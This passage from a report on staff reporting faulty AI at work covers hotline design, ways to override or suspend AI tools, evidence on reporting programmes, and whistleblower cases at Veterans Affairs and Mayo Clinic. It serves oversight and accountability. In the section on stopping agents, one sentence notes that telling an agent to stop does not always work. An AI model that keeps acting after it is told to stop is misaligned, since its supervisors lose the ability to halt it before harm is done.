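An organisation could set up a separate channel for AI concerns or, as ISO/IEC 42001 allows, add them to its existing hotline or incident system. A general channel helps because staff often cannot tell whether software caused a problem. The claims reviewer knows that the denials are wrong but may not know that a tool recommended them. An American consultant told ACFE and The IIA that employees should be able to submit any concern and let the intake team sort it, because matters go unreported when employees have to make that judgement themselves. A separate channel may also receive so few reports that its staff get little practice and anonymous reporters are easier to identify.

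The argument for a separate channel is that its staff would know to ask which version of the system was running and to save the logs that day, while a general hotline's staff may not. In the survey by ACFE and The IIA, 53% of respondents whose organisation had a fraud department rated its hotline very or extremely effective, compared with 35% of those without one. These figures measure the opinions of people who often help to run the programmes, and an organisation that can afford a fraud department may do other things better too. They also concern specialist investigators, who can work just as well behind a general hotline. Only 2% of respondents named knowledgeable investigators when asked what makes a hotline succeed, perhaps because they took them for granted, which would be a mistake with AI.

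Most organisations would probably do better with a single reporting channel for staff, backed by AI specialists. The form could ask whether software suggested, wrote or decided anything, and a "yes" or "don't know" would send a copy to the specialists at once. At one company in the survey, a group from human resources, security, legal, compliance and internal audit meets regularly to assign reports to investigators. Adding someone who understands the company's AI tools would cost little, but that person would need to be able to save the evidence without waiting for a meeting. A large bank with hundreds of models and frequent reports might still justify a separate channel for AI concerns.

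### Overriding one answer and suspending the system

An employee can override an AI system's output within seconds, using what she knows about the person in front of her. If she is wrong, the mistake affects one case, and a colleague may catch it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, human oversight can include reviewers with the authority to override an AI system's decisions, and users can receive information on how and when to do so. But an override leaves the system running for everyone else. The authority is also of little use if the software has no override function or if managers penalise staff for using it.

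A committee can suspend the tool for everyone. It can consider evidence that no single employee has, such as the sample of 200 denials, and weigh the harm of stopping the tool. A wrong decision affects thousands of people, so it makes sense to require more evidence than one person's judgement. But committees are slow. If the insurer's committee meets monthly and the tool stays in use between meetings, the insurer could wrongly deny about 600 more claims before the committee votes.

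It would help to give one named person, such as the tool's owner or an executive on duty, the power to restrict it for a few days. The restriction would end unless the committee renewed it, so a mistaken one could not last long. Overrides could also trigger a review. If staff reject the tool's recommendations twice as often as usual in a week, someone should find out why.

Staff need a faster way to stop agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* explains that agents' autonomy makes them act faster and makes it harder for people to intervene. An agent may finish sending payments before anyone can reach an executive, so whoever supervises it should be able to stop it without asking permission. The supervisor should be able to cut off the agent's access to accounts and files, because telling an agent to stop does not always work.

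The main objection to making a system easy to stop is that people lose a useful service. A hospital that turns off a sepsis alert because nurses complain about false alarms also loses its correct warnings. Suspending the insurer's tool would delay payments to patients whose claims it handles correctly. If many people can stop a system, some will do so by mistake, and managers may respond by ignoring the next warning.

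A partial restriction can avoid much of this disruption. The insurer could keep processing the tool's payment recommendations as before but require staff to read the whole file before denying a claim. At 15 minutes a file, reviewing 4,000 denials a month would take 1,000 hours, the work of about seven full-time employees, and might prevent most of the 600 wrongful denials. Preparing backup systems and setting thresholds in advance, as NIST advises, also makes a stop less disruptive.

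This reply holds only if the organisation has a working backup. If the insurer has dismissed the staff who used to read the files, or if those staff wrongly denied 20% of claims themselves, stopping the tool could leave patients worse off. An organisation should measure how well its staff do a task before it gives the task to an AI system, and keep enough of them to take it back.

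## What reporting programmes achieve

Researchers have measured what reporting programmes achieve against fraud, harassment and medical error. Their results are the best available guide to what an employer could expect if staff began reporting faulty AI. But some of the benefit depends on having a wrongdoer to catch, and often no one has done anything wrong when an AI system is faulty.

### How much staff use hotlines

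The largest set of figures comes from NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines and software for handling reports. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees, which received 2.37 million reports in 2025. Retail is the largest industry in the data, followed by health care and then finance. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest figure NAVEX has recorded. At that rate, a hospital with 3,000 staff would receive about 50 reports a year.

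Investigators at the median organisation found 44% of allegations at least partly true, down from 46% in 2024. The rate was 50% when reporters gave their names and 34% when they didn't. These rates exclude cases where investigators had too little information to decide. The median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28. NAVEX suggests that staff cuts, harder cases and AI tools that require extra human checking may have slowed investigations, but its data cannot show which.

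The typical report also arrives eight days after the event, so anything in a developer's 30-day logs may be gone before the case closes.

Investigators confirmed only 16% of complaints of retaliation. Some staff may misjudge why a manager gave them a poor rating. But retaliation is also hard to prove, because a manager can nearly always offer another reason for the rating, and the investigators usually work for the employer. Such complaints made up 1.2% of all reports, but NAVEX warns boards that a low number does not necessarily mean a low risk. An employee punished for a first report has little reason to trust the same channel again.

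NAVEX counts only organisations that received at least ten reports in the year, so the figures leave out hotlines that are rarely or never used. This affects small organisations most, because a firm with 500 employees needs two reports per 100 employees to qualify. The rule probably helps to explain why organisations with fewer than 2,500 staff have the highest median, at 3.27. The data also come from NAVEX's own systems, and the company benefits if hotlines look popular, although it publishes unflattering results such as the slower closures.

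The totals also depend on what an employer records. Organisations that log concerns from every source, including conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for those that log only phone calls and web forms. Investigators confirmed 60% of the reports made by means other than phone or web form, mostly in person, and 33% of those made by phone. A bank that relied only on its hotline would probably miss many of its staff's best-founded concerns about AI.

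### Whether anyone counts AI faults

None of NAVEX's 24 risk types is for AI, so an employer that receives a report about a faulty AI system has to file it under another type. NAVEX mentions AI only as a trend in business and as a tool for handling cases. The examples in this table are based on NAVEX's definitions, and the figures cover all reports of each type in 2025.

| Risk type | AI concern that might go there | Share of all reports | Found true | Median days to close |
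|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and protection | An agent opens customers' files without a reason | 5.3% | 74% | 26 |
| Product quality and safety | A tool that the company sells gives unsafe advice | 0.7% | 69% | 36 |
| Other business integrity | A claims tool wrongly refuses treatment | 23.1% | 60% | 29 |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | A credit model distorts a bank's estimate of its loan losses | 2.3% | 46% | 40 |
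| Discrimination | Software unfairly rejects women for promotion | 5.6% | 32% | 32 |
| Other | Anything else | 4.4% | 47% | 25 |

NAVEX's definition of discrimination covers only employees, so a loan officer's report that a credit model treats applicants from one country unfairly would belong under "other business integrity". This category also includes complaints about the quality of patient care and about fraud against Medicare. It grew from 14.5% of reports in 2022 to 23.1% in 2025, and a few thousand AI complaints could have contributed to the growth without anyone noticing.

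The 2.37 million reports may therefore include many about AI or hardly any. Without a category for AI, nobody can tell from these figures whether staff are silent about it or whether AI complaints are rising.

### Whether more reports mean fewer lawsuits

Executives may take a large number of reports as a bad sign. In a 2018 article published by NAVEX Global, accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch say that many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling its staff about the hotline.

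Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that firms with more internal reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. They analysed nearly two million reports to over 1,000 publicly traded American firms, without seeing names or the text of the reports. They judged how actively a firm used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often managers reviewed them.

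The best-known percentages come from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 firms. The pair summarised it in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They compared firms whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation. If use followed a bell curve, this would be the gap between an average firm and one that used its system more than about five in six others did. Over the next three years, the more active firm had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Over one year, the differences were 3.9% and 8.9%. For a firm that would otherwise have 15 lawsuits pending, 6.9% is about one lawsuit.

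This is a correlation, and good management could explain it even if the hotline had no effect. A company whose executives listen to staff will probably receive more reports and also treat its customers and workers better, so fewer of them sue. The study's results fit this explanation. Active firms were older and more profitable, while firms with weaker corporate governance used their systems less. A chief executive's willingness to hear bad news is much harder to adjust for than a firm's age or profit. Lawsuits may also affect reporting, if a company that expects to be sued discourages staff from putting complaints in writing.

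Stubben and Welch reply that if reports simply reflected how much was going wrong, firms with more reports would also have more lawsuits, but they had fewer. They also found no sign that firms with more reports had more whistleblowers going to regulators. They conclude that reports help managers deal with problems early. Their argument rules out the idea that a busy hotline is merely a symptom of a bad company, but good management could still be the cause of both the reports and the fewer lawsuits. A large bank could test whether reporting itself helps by promoting its hotline at a random half of its branches and comparing later complaints and losses with those at the other half.

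The study is not fully independent of the NAVEX figures. Welch explained in Security Magazine that its data came from the same company, so one vendor's customers supply both the usual benchmark and the usual evidence that reporting benefits companies.

### A test of 250 hotlines

Neither source shows what happens to an employee who tries to use a hotline. In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested this by sending invented inquiries to companies. A fifth of the nearly 250 firms had an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. About 10% did not respond in time.

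*The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method. Soltes drew the firms at random from two indexes of large and medium-sized American companies. Over two months he sent each firm four inquiries in random order, about manipulated accounts, a bribe, harassment and discrimination. In each, he asked for advice about something that might be about to happen, partly because the university's lawyers worried about the legal risk of making false reports. He checked for a reply after about two weeks. The firms gave the harassment and discrimination inquiries as much attention as the financial ones, so companies do not seem to run hotlines only to satisfy the law on accounting complaints.

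Firms can reply promptly and still handle a report badly. Some firms that other data marked as likely to have weak financial controls told the person asking about the bribe that it was acceptable to go ahead, without asking for more information. Another 13% of all firms discouraged anonymous reports. Firms with weak controls or recent violations, which most needed to hear from frightened employees, were somewhat more likely to do so.

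Soltes tested the reply to reports but could not see whether anyone investigated them. The paper gives an example of the difference an investigation can make. A forensic audit manager at ADT, an American home security company, wrote that its hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year but that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. Over two years, staff had made more than seven calls about one scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. If ADT had investigated the first call properly, the loss might have been only $7,000.

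The sample probably makes hotlines look better than they are, because large companies are more likely to have compliance departments. Soltes also left out phone reports, after a pilot showed that the skill of the person taking the call strongly affected what the company received. About a quarter of the reports in NAVEX's data still arrive by phone. If a caller says an AI tool "reads 'walks with help' as 'walks'" and the call handler writes "computer error in claims", the investigator won't get the detail they need.

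### Frauds found through tips

The strongest evidence that employees find things other checks miss comes from fraud cases. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analyses 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. In banking and financial services, tips uncovered 40% of 439 cases. Employees supplied 55% of all tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

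The 43% is a share of discovered frauds. Nobody knows how many went undiscovered, so unlike the inspector general's figure for hospitals, it doesn't measure the share of all frauds that tips uncovered. If staff reported one fraud in ten and auditors found hardly any, tips would still account for most of the cases in the data.

ACFE also reports that organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000 per fraud, compared with $150,000 for those without one, and discovered the fraud after 12 months instead of 17. These comparisons have the same weakness as the lawsuit figures. In the study, 85% of the larger organisations had a hotline, compared with 24% of those with fewer than 100 employees. The larger ones were also much more likely to have internal auditors, fraud training and data monitoring, so hotlines may account for only some of the differences.

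One of the association's claims overstates the effect of fraud training. The association says that employees whose organisations provided training were more than twice as likely to submit a useful tip, because 71% of the employees who gave tips had training and 29% did not. But 67% of the organisations in the study trained their employees, so about 67% of tips would have come from trained staff even if training had no effect. After adjusting for this, organisations with training produced about 1.2 times as many tips per case as those without it. This small gain could reflect other differences between the two groups.

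### Training hospital staff to speak up

Hospitals have tested training more directly, though mostly by asking staff how they feel afterwards. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes two studies that taught anaesthesiologists methods for speaking up and gave them chances to challenge a colleague in simulated operations. Participants spoke up more after the workshop in the study by Pian-Smith and colleagues, but there was no statistically significant change in the one by Raemer and colleagues. Pian-Smith's team had told participants they would have chances to practise speaking up, and had expected even higher scores.

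The results outside the simulator are also mixed. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* concludes that training in communication skills is not enough by itself. A simple chart for passing on concerns seemed to help hospital staff do so in real time, although the evidence comes from staff who chose to answer a survey. Even where hospitals had taken a strong stand against retaliation, some frontline staff remained reluctant to raise concerns. Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023), in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, describe the results of speaking-up programmes as disappointing and blame an unsupportive professional and organisational culture.

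Training the managers may work better. *From blame to learning*, a study from 2026, tested a course for head nurses on "just culture", an approach in which managers distinguish honest errors from reckless conduct and do not punish people for honest errors. The head nurses' average test score rose from 61.0 to 88.5. Their staff then kept silent less and reported errors more often and more accurately. The study compared the same wards before and after the course, so something else that changed in those months could explain part of the improvement. Still, measuring changes in how the managers' staff report errors is a more demanding test than asking trainees whether they feel more confident.

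Telling staff more about the task at hand may also help them speak up. *Feeling better informined and more confident to speak up* reports a before-and-after study of structured briefings during operations. Staff rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how easily they could speak up. Scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating staff gave higher ratings once the briefings began, while trainee surgeons' ratings, which were high from the start, did not change. A similar briefing on what an AI tool does and where it tends to fail would cost little, but this study did not test one.

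Some researchers have found larger effects on formal reports. A survey in the review *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* found that nurses with training were almost three times as likely to submit incident reports as those without it. However, nurses who attend safety courses may have been more likely to report anyway. Reporting in the survey was also associated with open communication, support from managers and feedback on errors, so training may not account for the whole difference.

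St Vincent's hospitals in Australia combined the two approaches in a programme called Ethos, which trained staff to speak up and gave them an online system for messages about colleagues' behaviour. *Evaluation of a culture change program to reduce unprofessional behaviours* counts 2,504 messages, of which 52.3% raised a problem and the rest gave praise. Nurses sent 20.1 messages per 100 staff and non-clinical staff 5.1. Billing clerks and schedulers also work with automated systems, so they would need more encouragement than nurses to report unsafe AI. According to *Hospital staff reports of coworker positive and unprofessional behaviours across eight hospitals*, staff at five hospitals also rated their own speaking-up skills more highly afterwards, though they may only have learned which answers the trainers wanted.

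### Faults with nobody to blame

A hotline works against fraud partly by deterrence. ACFE argues that better detection makes staff expect to be caught and may discourage them from stealing. Deterrence will not reduce the number of faults in a claims tool, because the tool cannot be discouraged. It could still affect the people around the tool, such as a manager tempted to leave a known fault out of a report to the board.

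Colleagues can also spot a fraudster without seeing the fraud. In 84% of the cases in the study, the culprit had shown at least one of ACFE's behavioural warning signs, such as refusing to take holidays or being unusually close to a supplier. Faulty software doesn't show these signs, so an employee has to recognise that an output is wrong.

On the other hand, routine checks should find a larger share of AI faults than of frauds, if the employer carries them out. Fraudsters tried to conceal what they had done in 89% of cases, often by forging or altering documents, whereas a claims tool leaves its mistakes in the files, where a doctor who checks a random sample can find them. Even for fraud, median losses were 53% lower at organisations that monitored their data than at those that didn't, and 33% lower at those with a hotline than at those without one. Better-run organisations probably have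 both, so these measures may not account for all of the difference.

Reports about physical safety may be a closer comparison for AI reports than fraud reports are, because a broken hoist can injure someone without anyone having behaved badly. In NAVEX's data, investigators confirmed 64% of health and safety reports, compared with 45% of harassment reports and 32% of discrimination reports. The median gap between event and report was five days for reports about the environment, health and safety, and eight days for those about workplace conduct. These figures suggest that reporting systems can handle faults with no culprit, and that staff may report them sooner. AI reports would probably do less well, because a bad risk score is much harder to see and confirm than a broken hoist.

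The outcomes of confirmed reports are a greater worry. About a third of the reports that investigators confirmed in 2025 ended in discipline, while 7.1% led to a review or change of policy. For reports about the environment, health and safety, 12.1% led to a review or change of policy. Disciplining a nurse who followed a faulty alert would leave the alert unfixed and discourage her colleagues from reporting the next one.

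## What happened when staff reported faulty AI

In two American cases, a person who reported a faulty AI system lost their job and brought a legal case. One happened at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the federal agency that provides health care and benefits to veterans, and the other at Mayo Clinic, a hospital system based in Minnesota. Neither case has gone to trial, so much of what follows is one side's account.

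### A claims tool at Veterans Affairs

The VA decides whether veterans with service-related injuries or illnesses qualify for monthly payments, so part of its work resembles an insurer's. Veterans describe their conditions in ordinary words, and somebody has to assign each condition to one of the VA's categories before staff can gather evidence and decide the claim. The VA built a machine learning tool, later called the Claims Attributes API, to do this sorting.

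The agency had reason to be proud of the tool. A fellow from another federal programme, which places technologists in government agencies for a time, built it with the office of the VA's chief technology officer. The programme's own account, Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Using machine learning to deliver veterans’ benefits faster*, says that what appears to be the same tool, under an earlier name, handled over 400,000 claims and saved $1.5 million in labour. The share of claims that entered the VA's system without manual work rose from 6.9% in June 2019 to 40.5% a year later. These figures don't show whether veterans got their decisions sooner.

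Babatunde Oguntade, a fellow from the same programme, joined the VA in October 2020 to help shorten the wait. Santiago (2026) reports in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* that Oguntade tested the tool, concluded that it "was giving wrong predictions", and told his supervisor in March 2021 that its advertised gains were not real. He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool was slowing them by five days on average, and by nine weeks when the submission was complicated.

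### How strong his evidence was

In *Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap* (2021), a post on a government website, Oguntade describes comparing claims that went through the tool with claims that staff entered by other means. The tool's claims entered the system about five hours sooner, but took 88.2 days on average to reach a decision, compared with 83 days for the rest.

The delay came later, while staff were working out what each claim contained. At this stage they add and remove medical conditions, tags about the veteran (for example, that he is homeless, which gives the claim priority) and tags about the claim (for example, that it involves Agent Orange, a toxic herbicide used in the Vietnam War). Oguntade measured how many days passed before the last change of each kind. He also fitted a formula to the manually entered claims to estimate how much each extra day of changes added to the total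 wait.

| Kind of entry | Days to last change, with the tool | Days to last change, without it | Added wait per extra day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 62 | 55 | 0.24 days |
| Tags about the veteran | 82 | 77 | 0.42 days |
| Tags about the claim | 59 | 53 | 0.51 days |

Multiplying each gap by its weight gives a rough idea of the effect:

0.24 × 7 + 0.42 × 5 + 0.51 × 6 ≈ 6.8 days

That is a little more than the 5.2 days he observed, which is reasonable agreement for a formula fitted to the other group of claims. But the calculation doesn't explain why the changes took longer. A claim that stays open for any reason gives staff more time to amend it.

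The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because even if only one in 20 of the 716,000 claims had gone through the tool, random variation would rarely produce a difference of more than a day. A bigger worry is that nobody assigned claims to the tool at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways he did not measure. He did find that the tool's claims listed fewer conditions, an average of nine compared with 11 for the others. This strengthens his finding, because the tool's claims should, if anything, have taken less time.

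He also counted only claims that arrived and closed between January 2020 and January 2021, which left out the slowest claims in both groups. If the VA was still expanding its use of the tool that year, more of the tool's claims would have arrived late in the period, so more of its slow ones would be missing and the real delay could have been longer than five days.

His evidence that the tool chose wrong categories is weaker, at least in the post. Staff kept about 84% of the conditions entered on a claim whether or not the claim had gone through the tool. Which categories count as wrong is also debatable. The post gives "ringing in the ear" as a complaint that should become "tinnitus", while the programme describes the tool as turning "ringing in my ears" into "hearing loss". The VA could reply that a broad category is good enough to send the veteran to the right specialist.

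The VA had promoted the tool as cutting the time to a decision by three to five days. Oguntade's figures made that hard to believe even before he compared the two groups. Staff took 3.8 days on average to enter a claim manually, and by his formula, entering every claim instantly would have shortened the process by only 2.6 days. The VA may have based this on earlier years, when entering a claim took weeks.

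An employee who processed claims could hardly have discovered any of this. Waits typically differed from the average by about 72 days, so five more would not stand out. About three people worked on each claim, in two or three places. Yet over 400,000 claims, a five-day delay would add up to two million days of waiting. Oguntade found the delay because he had access to records of every step and the training to analyse them.

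### The relaunch and his removal

According to Santiago, the VA approved a blog post by Oguntade about the problems in April 2021. It then began using a new version of the tool with the same classifier, the part that chose the category. In May, Oguntade took his concerns to the chief technology officer. The VA withdrew the tool in July because the model "likely does not reduce" the time veterans wait. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending Oguntade's contract. The VA removed him on 7 July with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

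The best support for Santiago's account is the VA's own reason for withdrawing the tool, though it is weaker than his claim. The VA accepted that the tool probably didn't work but, in the words Santiago quotes, did not accept that it made things worse. The difference matters because a tool that has no effect on waiting times wastes money, whereas one that adds five days harms the people it was supposed to help.

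The VA might have been able to defend the relaunch. In the government website's version of the post, dated 14 June 2021, Oguntade blames the delay on "possible operational inefficiencies" and writes that the new version "may speed up" claims because it would add the first tags at the start. By his own formula, tagging at the start offered the largest possible savings, up to 32 days for tags about the veteran and 27 for tags about the claim. A manager who read only the post could have thought that the new version followed his advice. He may have told his supervisor more bluntly that the classifier was wrong, but the post did not make that clear. Employees who need approval to publish a criticism will often soften it, and managers may remember the softer version.

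The chief technology officer's office had helped build the tool, so the officer was not an independent judge. Because Oguntade also worked with that office, the officer was the person best placed to understand his analysis, but also had the most to lose from it. The VA has an inspector general and an office that handles whistleblowers' complaints, but Santiago does not say whether Oguntade went to either.

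Oguntade appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to being fired. The board dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the VA had retaliated. On 22 September 2026, more than five years after he lost his job, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that decision in *Oguntade v. MSPB*. The judges found that he had alleged enough about gross mismanagement for the board to hear the case, and called his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported". They did not find that the tool had harmed veterans or that the VA had punished him.

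One judge wrote in a concurring opinion that the ruling should not discourage the VA from experimenting with ways to clear its backlog, but that the agency seemed to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts to raise concerns. Santiago's account doesn't include the VA's explanation, and the board, not the VA, was the opposing party in the appeal. The timing looks bad, but the VA may yet show that it had other reasons for ending the contract.

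### A hidden error rate alleged at Mayo Clinic

Traci Tamiko Eto joined Mayo Clinic in December 2023 as director of research operations, in charge of 36 employees and three managers. Her job included aligning Mayo's research with federal standards for AI. She sued Mayo on 6 July 2026, and almost everything public about the dispute comes from her complaint, which Romero (2026) summarises in *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints*.

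Eto alleges that her supervisor and the senior chair of Mayo's institutional review board, the committee that must review research on people, pushed to skip or rush that review on several projects. MedCity News (2026) reports that one was a study of Mayo's digital assistant. She also alleges that a study team deleted unfavourable results to hide a 67% error rate. Digital Health Insights' *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Mayo Clinic’s AI puts patient data, safety at risk* (2026) links that figure to an AI assistant and also reports her allegation that Mayo put unapproved software into live clinical work.

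The figure is alarming but hard to interpret, because it depends on what the team counted as an error and how difficult the test was. A prototype that fails two-thirds of a deliberately hard test might harm nobody if it never reaches a patient. Deleting the results would be serious whatever the figure meant, because everyone who later had to approve the tool would be relying on a false record.

Ten separate whistleblower reports raised similar concerns about the same project, according to the complaint. A court could probably check this allegation more easily than the others, since a report made through a formal channel should have a date and a case number. If the reports exist, staff spoke up repeatedly, and the question would be what the recipients did with the reports. But several people may have been repeating what one colleague had seen, so the reports may not be ten independent observations.

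Eto says she took her concerns to a senior leader, who told her that fixing the issue would require "political capital" he wasn't willing to use. She says someone told her on another occasion that a colleague had "Commander's intent", a military term for the aim that subordinates should carry out, and that she shouldn't ask him to justify bypassing full review. In February 2025 she made a report to Mayo's legal department.

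She says the retaliation began within days. Managers dropped her from leadership meetings and replaced her with a subordinate, and an engineering director warned her that senior leaders wanted to get rid of her as soon as possible. In March she received a $7,000 raise, to about $166,000, and a note calling her a "valuable partner". Weeks later, she says, Mayo told her to resign or face consequences in her personnel file, then put her on a corrective plan, citing poor "cultural fit".

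Both sides could use the raise as evidence. Eto can argue that she received a thank-you note and a raise of more than 4% in March, so there must be some other reason she was considered unsuitable by April. Mayo could argue that an employer that wanted to punish her for the February report would not have given her a raise a month later. Much depends on who approved the raise, when, and whether they knew about her report.

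She told human resources that the plan was retaliation. After a review she calls cursory, the department found that the plan did not violate company policy. That is the only finding in the case so far, and it comes from the employer she is suing. It concerns how Mayo treated her and does not address whether anyone deleted results.

Eto then went on medical leave, with diagnoses of anxiety and a depressive episode. She alleges that Mayo approved the leave only after she hired a lawyer, and that it eliminated her job during the leave, in a layoff that affected nobody else. She applied for 15 other jobs at Mayo and got one interview, and her employment ended on 1 December 2025. She also accuses Mayo of keeping a "ghost file" that marks people who raise compliance concerns as ineligible for rehire in systems that outside employers can check. If that is true, reporting a concern could make it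 harder for an employee to get a job at another hospital.

Mayo told Fierce Healthcare (*Former Mayo Clinic research director sues system over alleged retaliation*) that it builds privacy, security, transparency and compliance into its AI work and conducts its research "in accordance with applicable laws and regulations", but declined to comment on active litigation. Its statement does not address the 67% figure or the ten reports. Mayo has since asked the court to dismiss the case, according to the local *Post Bulletin*, as cited by Paubox, a company that sells secure email to health care organisations. A dismissal might depend on whether the laws she relies on, chiefly the False Claims Act, cover what she reported, so it might not settle the allegations about the assistant.

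Mayo Clinic's *Anti-Retaliation Policy* forbids the treatment she describes. It protects staff who report problems inside or outside the organisation, including problems with research, quality of care, patient safety and privacy. Her reports seem to fit several of these categories. Romero's summary of the complaint mentions no change to the AI assistant, so it is unclear whether her year and a half of warnings led to any.

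### Reports from people with less access

Oguntade and Eto were specialists whose jobs involved examining AI or the rules for it, and both could describe a concern in terms a lawyer or judge would recognise. Ward nurses and claims clerks are more likely to encounter a faulty output, but their reports seldom leave such a clear record.

In July 2026, Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of Congress from Illinois, said that some VA employees had reported that claims technologies were producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Speaking through a politician protects the employees' names and gets the attention of senior officials. But her general statement gave no claim number or software version that anyone could check, and she made it during an argument about staffing, in which Democrats were worried about cuts.

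Nurses' complaints can be just as hard to trace. Wells and Park begin with Susan, a fictional nurse who combines the experiences of real ones. An AI scheduling system has given her a shift she had asked not to work, and after a week of asking she has found nobody on staff who can override it. Timpani, a scheduling product, is one of the three tools that the researchers examine in depth. Using a composite character helps to protect the nurses who took part, but no hospital can respond to a fictional nurse's complaint. Unlike Oguntade and Eto, who knew whom to tell, Susan could find nobody with the power to act.

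The closest example from a bank is the dispute over the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's voice bot. Unlike Oguntade and Eto, the staff there had a union that could act without an employee having to sign a complaint, and they got the result they wanted within weeks. But their complaint was about the bot's effect on workload, and it's hard to say whether the same route would work for a fault that harmed customers but didn't affect staff numbers.

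### Why successful reports stay hidden

The public learned about Oguntade and Eto because they went to court after losing their jobs. If the VA had withdrawn the tool in March 2021 and thanked the employee who reported it, there would have been no appeal or ruling, and perhaps only a line in a project log. A hospital that fixes its note-writing tool after a nurse's report has little reason to announce that the tool was faulty. Lawsuits therefore make the outcome of a typical report look worse than it is.

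They may also give too cheerful a picture. Some employees who lose their jobs can't afford a lawyer or don't want a future employer to find their name in a court record. Others settle, often on terms that forbid them to discuss the case. Suppose 1,000 employees report a faulty AI system in a year, and consider two possibilities:

| | Employers mostly listen | Employers mostly retaliate |
|---|---|---|
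| Reports | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faults that employers fix | 950 | 50 |
| Reporters who lose their jobs | 10 | 200 |
| Reporters who settle, give up or move on | 5 | 195 |
| Reporters who sue | 5 | 5 |

These numbers are invented, but someone reading the news would see the same five lawsuits in both examples. Public cases, whether two or 20, cannot show how often employers ignore reports about AI or punish the staff who file them.

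The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Whistleblower Disclosure Leads to Improvements in VA Refund Process* (2026) announces that a disclosure led the VA to improve a refund process, benefiting hundreds of thousands of veterans. The office, which handles federal employees' disclosures, notified the president and Congress of the VA's investigation, so the outcome became public without a lawsuit. The office does not describe the refund problem as an AI fault, but the case shows that the VA can investigate a report and fix what it finds, although Oguntade's experience suggests otherwise.

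Even with this office, the public learns very little about reports of faulty AI. POGO, an independent group that monitors the US government, reports that the office received 1,255 cases involving the VA in the 2023 financial year, most of them disclosures or complaints about treatment at work. That figure doesn't separate out AI, so some of those cases may have involved faulty software. Banks and private hospitals do not normally write to the president when an employee's concern is confirmed.

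The two cases can't show how common retaliation is, but they do show some of what can happen. Oguntade's case shows that strong data and a good performance rating are not enough to protect a job, that an agency may withdraw a tool and remove its critic in the same week, and that withdrawing a tool can take months even when the analysis already exists. If Eto's allegations are true, her case shows that an organisation can receive ten similar reports about one project and still force out a manager who raised the same kind of concerns.

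Employers could provide better evidence without naming anyone. A hospital system or a bank could publish how many reports about AI it received each year, how many led to a change to the AI, and what share of the people who made them still worked there 12 months later, compared with similar staff who had made no report. That comparison would give some sign of retaliation even if nobody had complained of it.

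## What United States law protects

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason unless a law or a contract forbids it. An employee who loses her job after reporting a faulty AI system therefore needs a law that covers her report. No single federal law covers everyone, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Congress has instead passed many narrower laws, often after a scandal. Those that apply to private companies mostly protect people who report a particular kind of illegal conduct.

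That leaves out many of the problems staff notice with AI, because a system can be inaccurate or even dangerous without breaking any law. Federal employees have broader protection, because the Whistleblower Protection Act also covers reports of gross mismanagement and of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The fellow whom Veterans Affairs removed therefore did not have to argue that its claims tool was illegal. A private insurer's employee with the same analysis would probably have had to connect it to a breach of the law.

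Most of these laws protect an employee who reasonably believed that the conduct was illegal, even if she was wrong. A reasonable belief that a tool works badly is not enough. In the three invented cases, whether the loan officer, the ward nurse and the insurer's nurse reviewer were protected would depend a good deal on how they worded their reports.

### The loan officer

For a loan officer who thinks that a credit model scores self-employed applicants too low, the best protection is the *Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 (CFPA)*, which covers anyone whose work relates to offering or providing a consumer financial product. The Act protects reports to an employer as much as reports to a regulator, even when reporting is part of the employee's ordinary duties, as it is for a model risk analyst whose job is to criticise models. It also protects an employee who refuses to take part in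 something she reasonably believes is unlawful. The Act applies to banks' service providers too, so staff at the vendor that runs a credit model may have the same rights.

However, the report must concern a law that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces. If the loan officer writes only that the scores are too low, she has reported a business problem, and the Act does not help her if her manager dismisses her for it. She could have a case if she also writes that the bank's refusal letters give untrue reasons, because that is a probable breach of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

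To win, the loan officer would have to show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The bank would then lose unless it proved, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She has 180 days from the dismissal to complain to the Secretary of Labor, and can go to federal court if the Secretary has issued no final order after 210 days. The CFPB once made it easier for technology workers to report possible breaches of consumer law, and warned that technology can contribute to discrimination in financial decisions. The bureau plays no part in complaints about dismissal, so hers could go ahead even if its current leaders ignored her report about the model.

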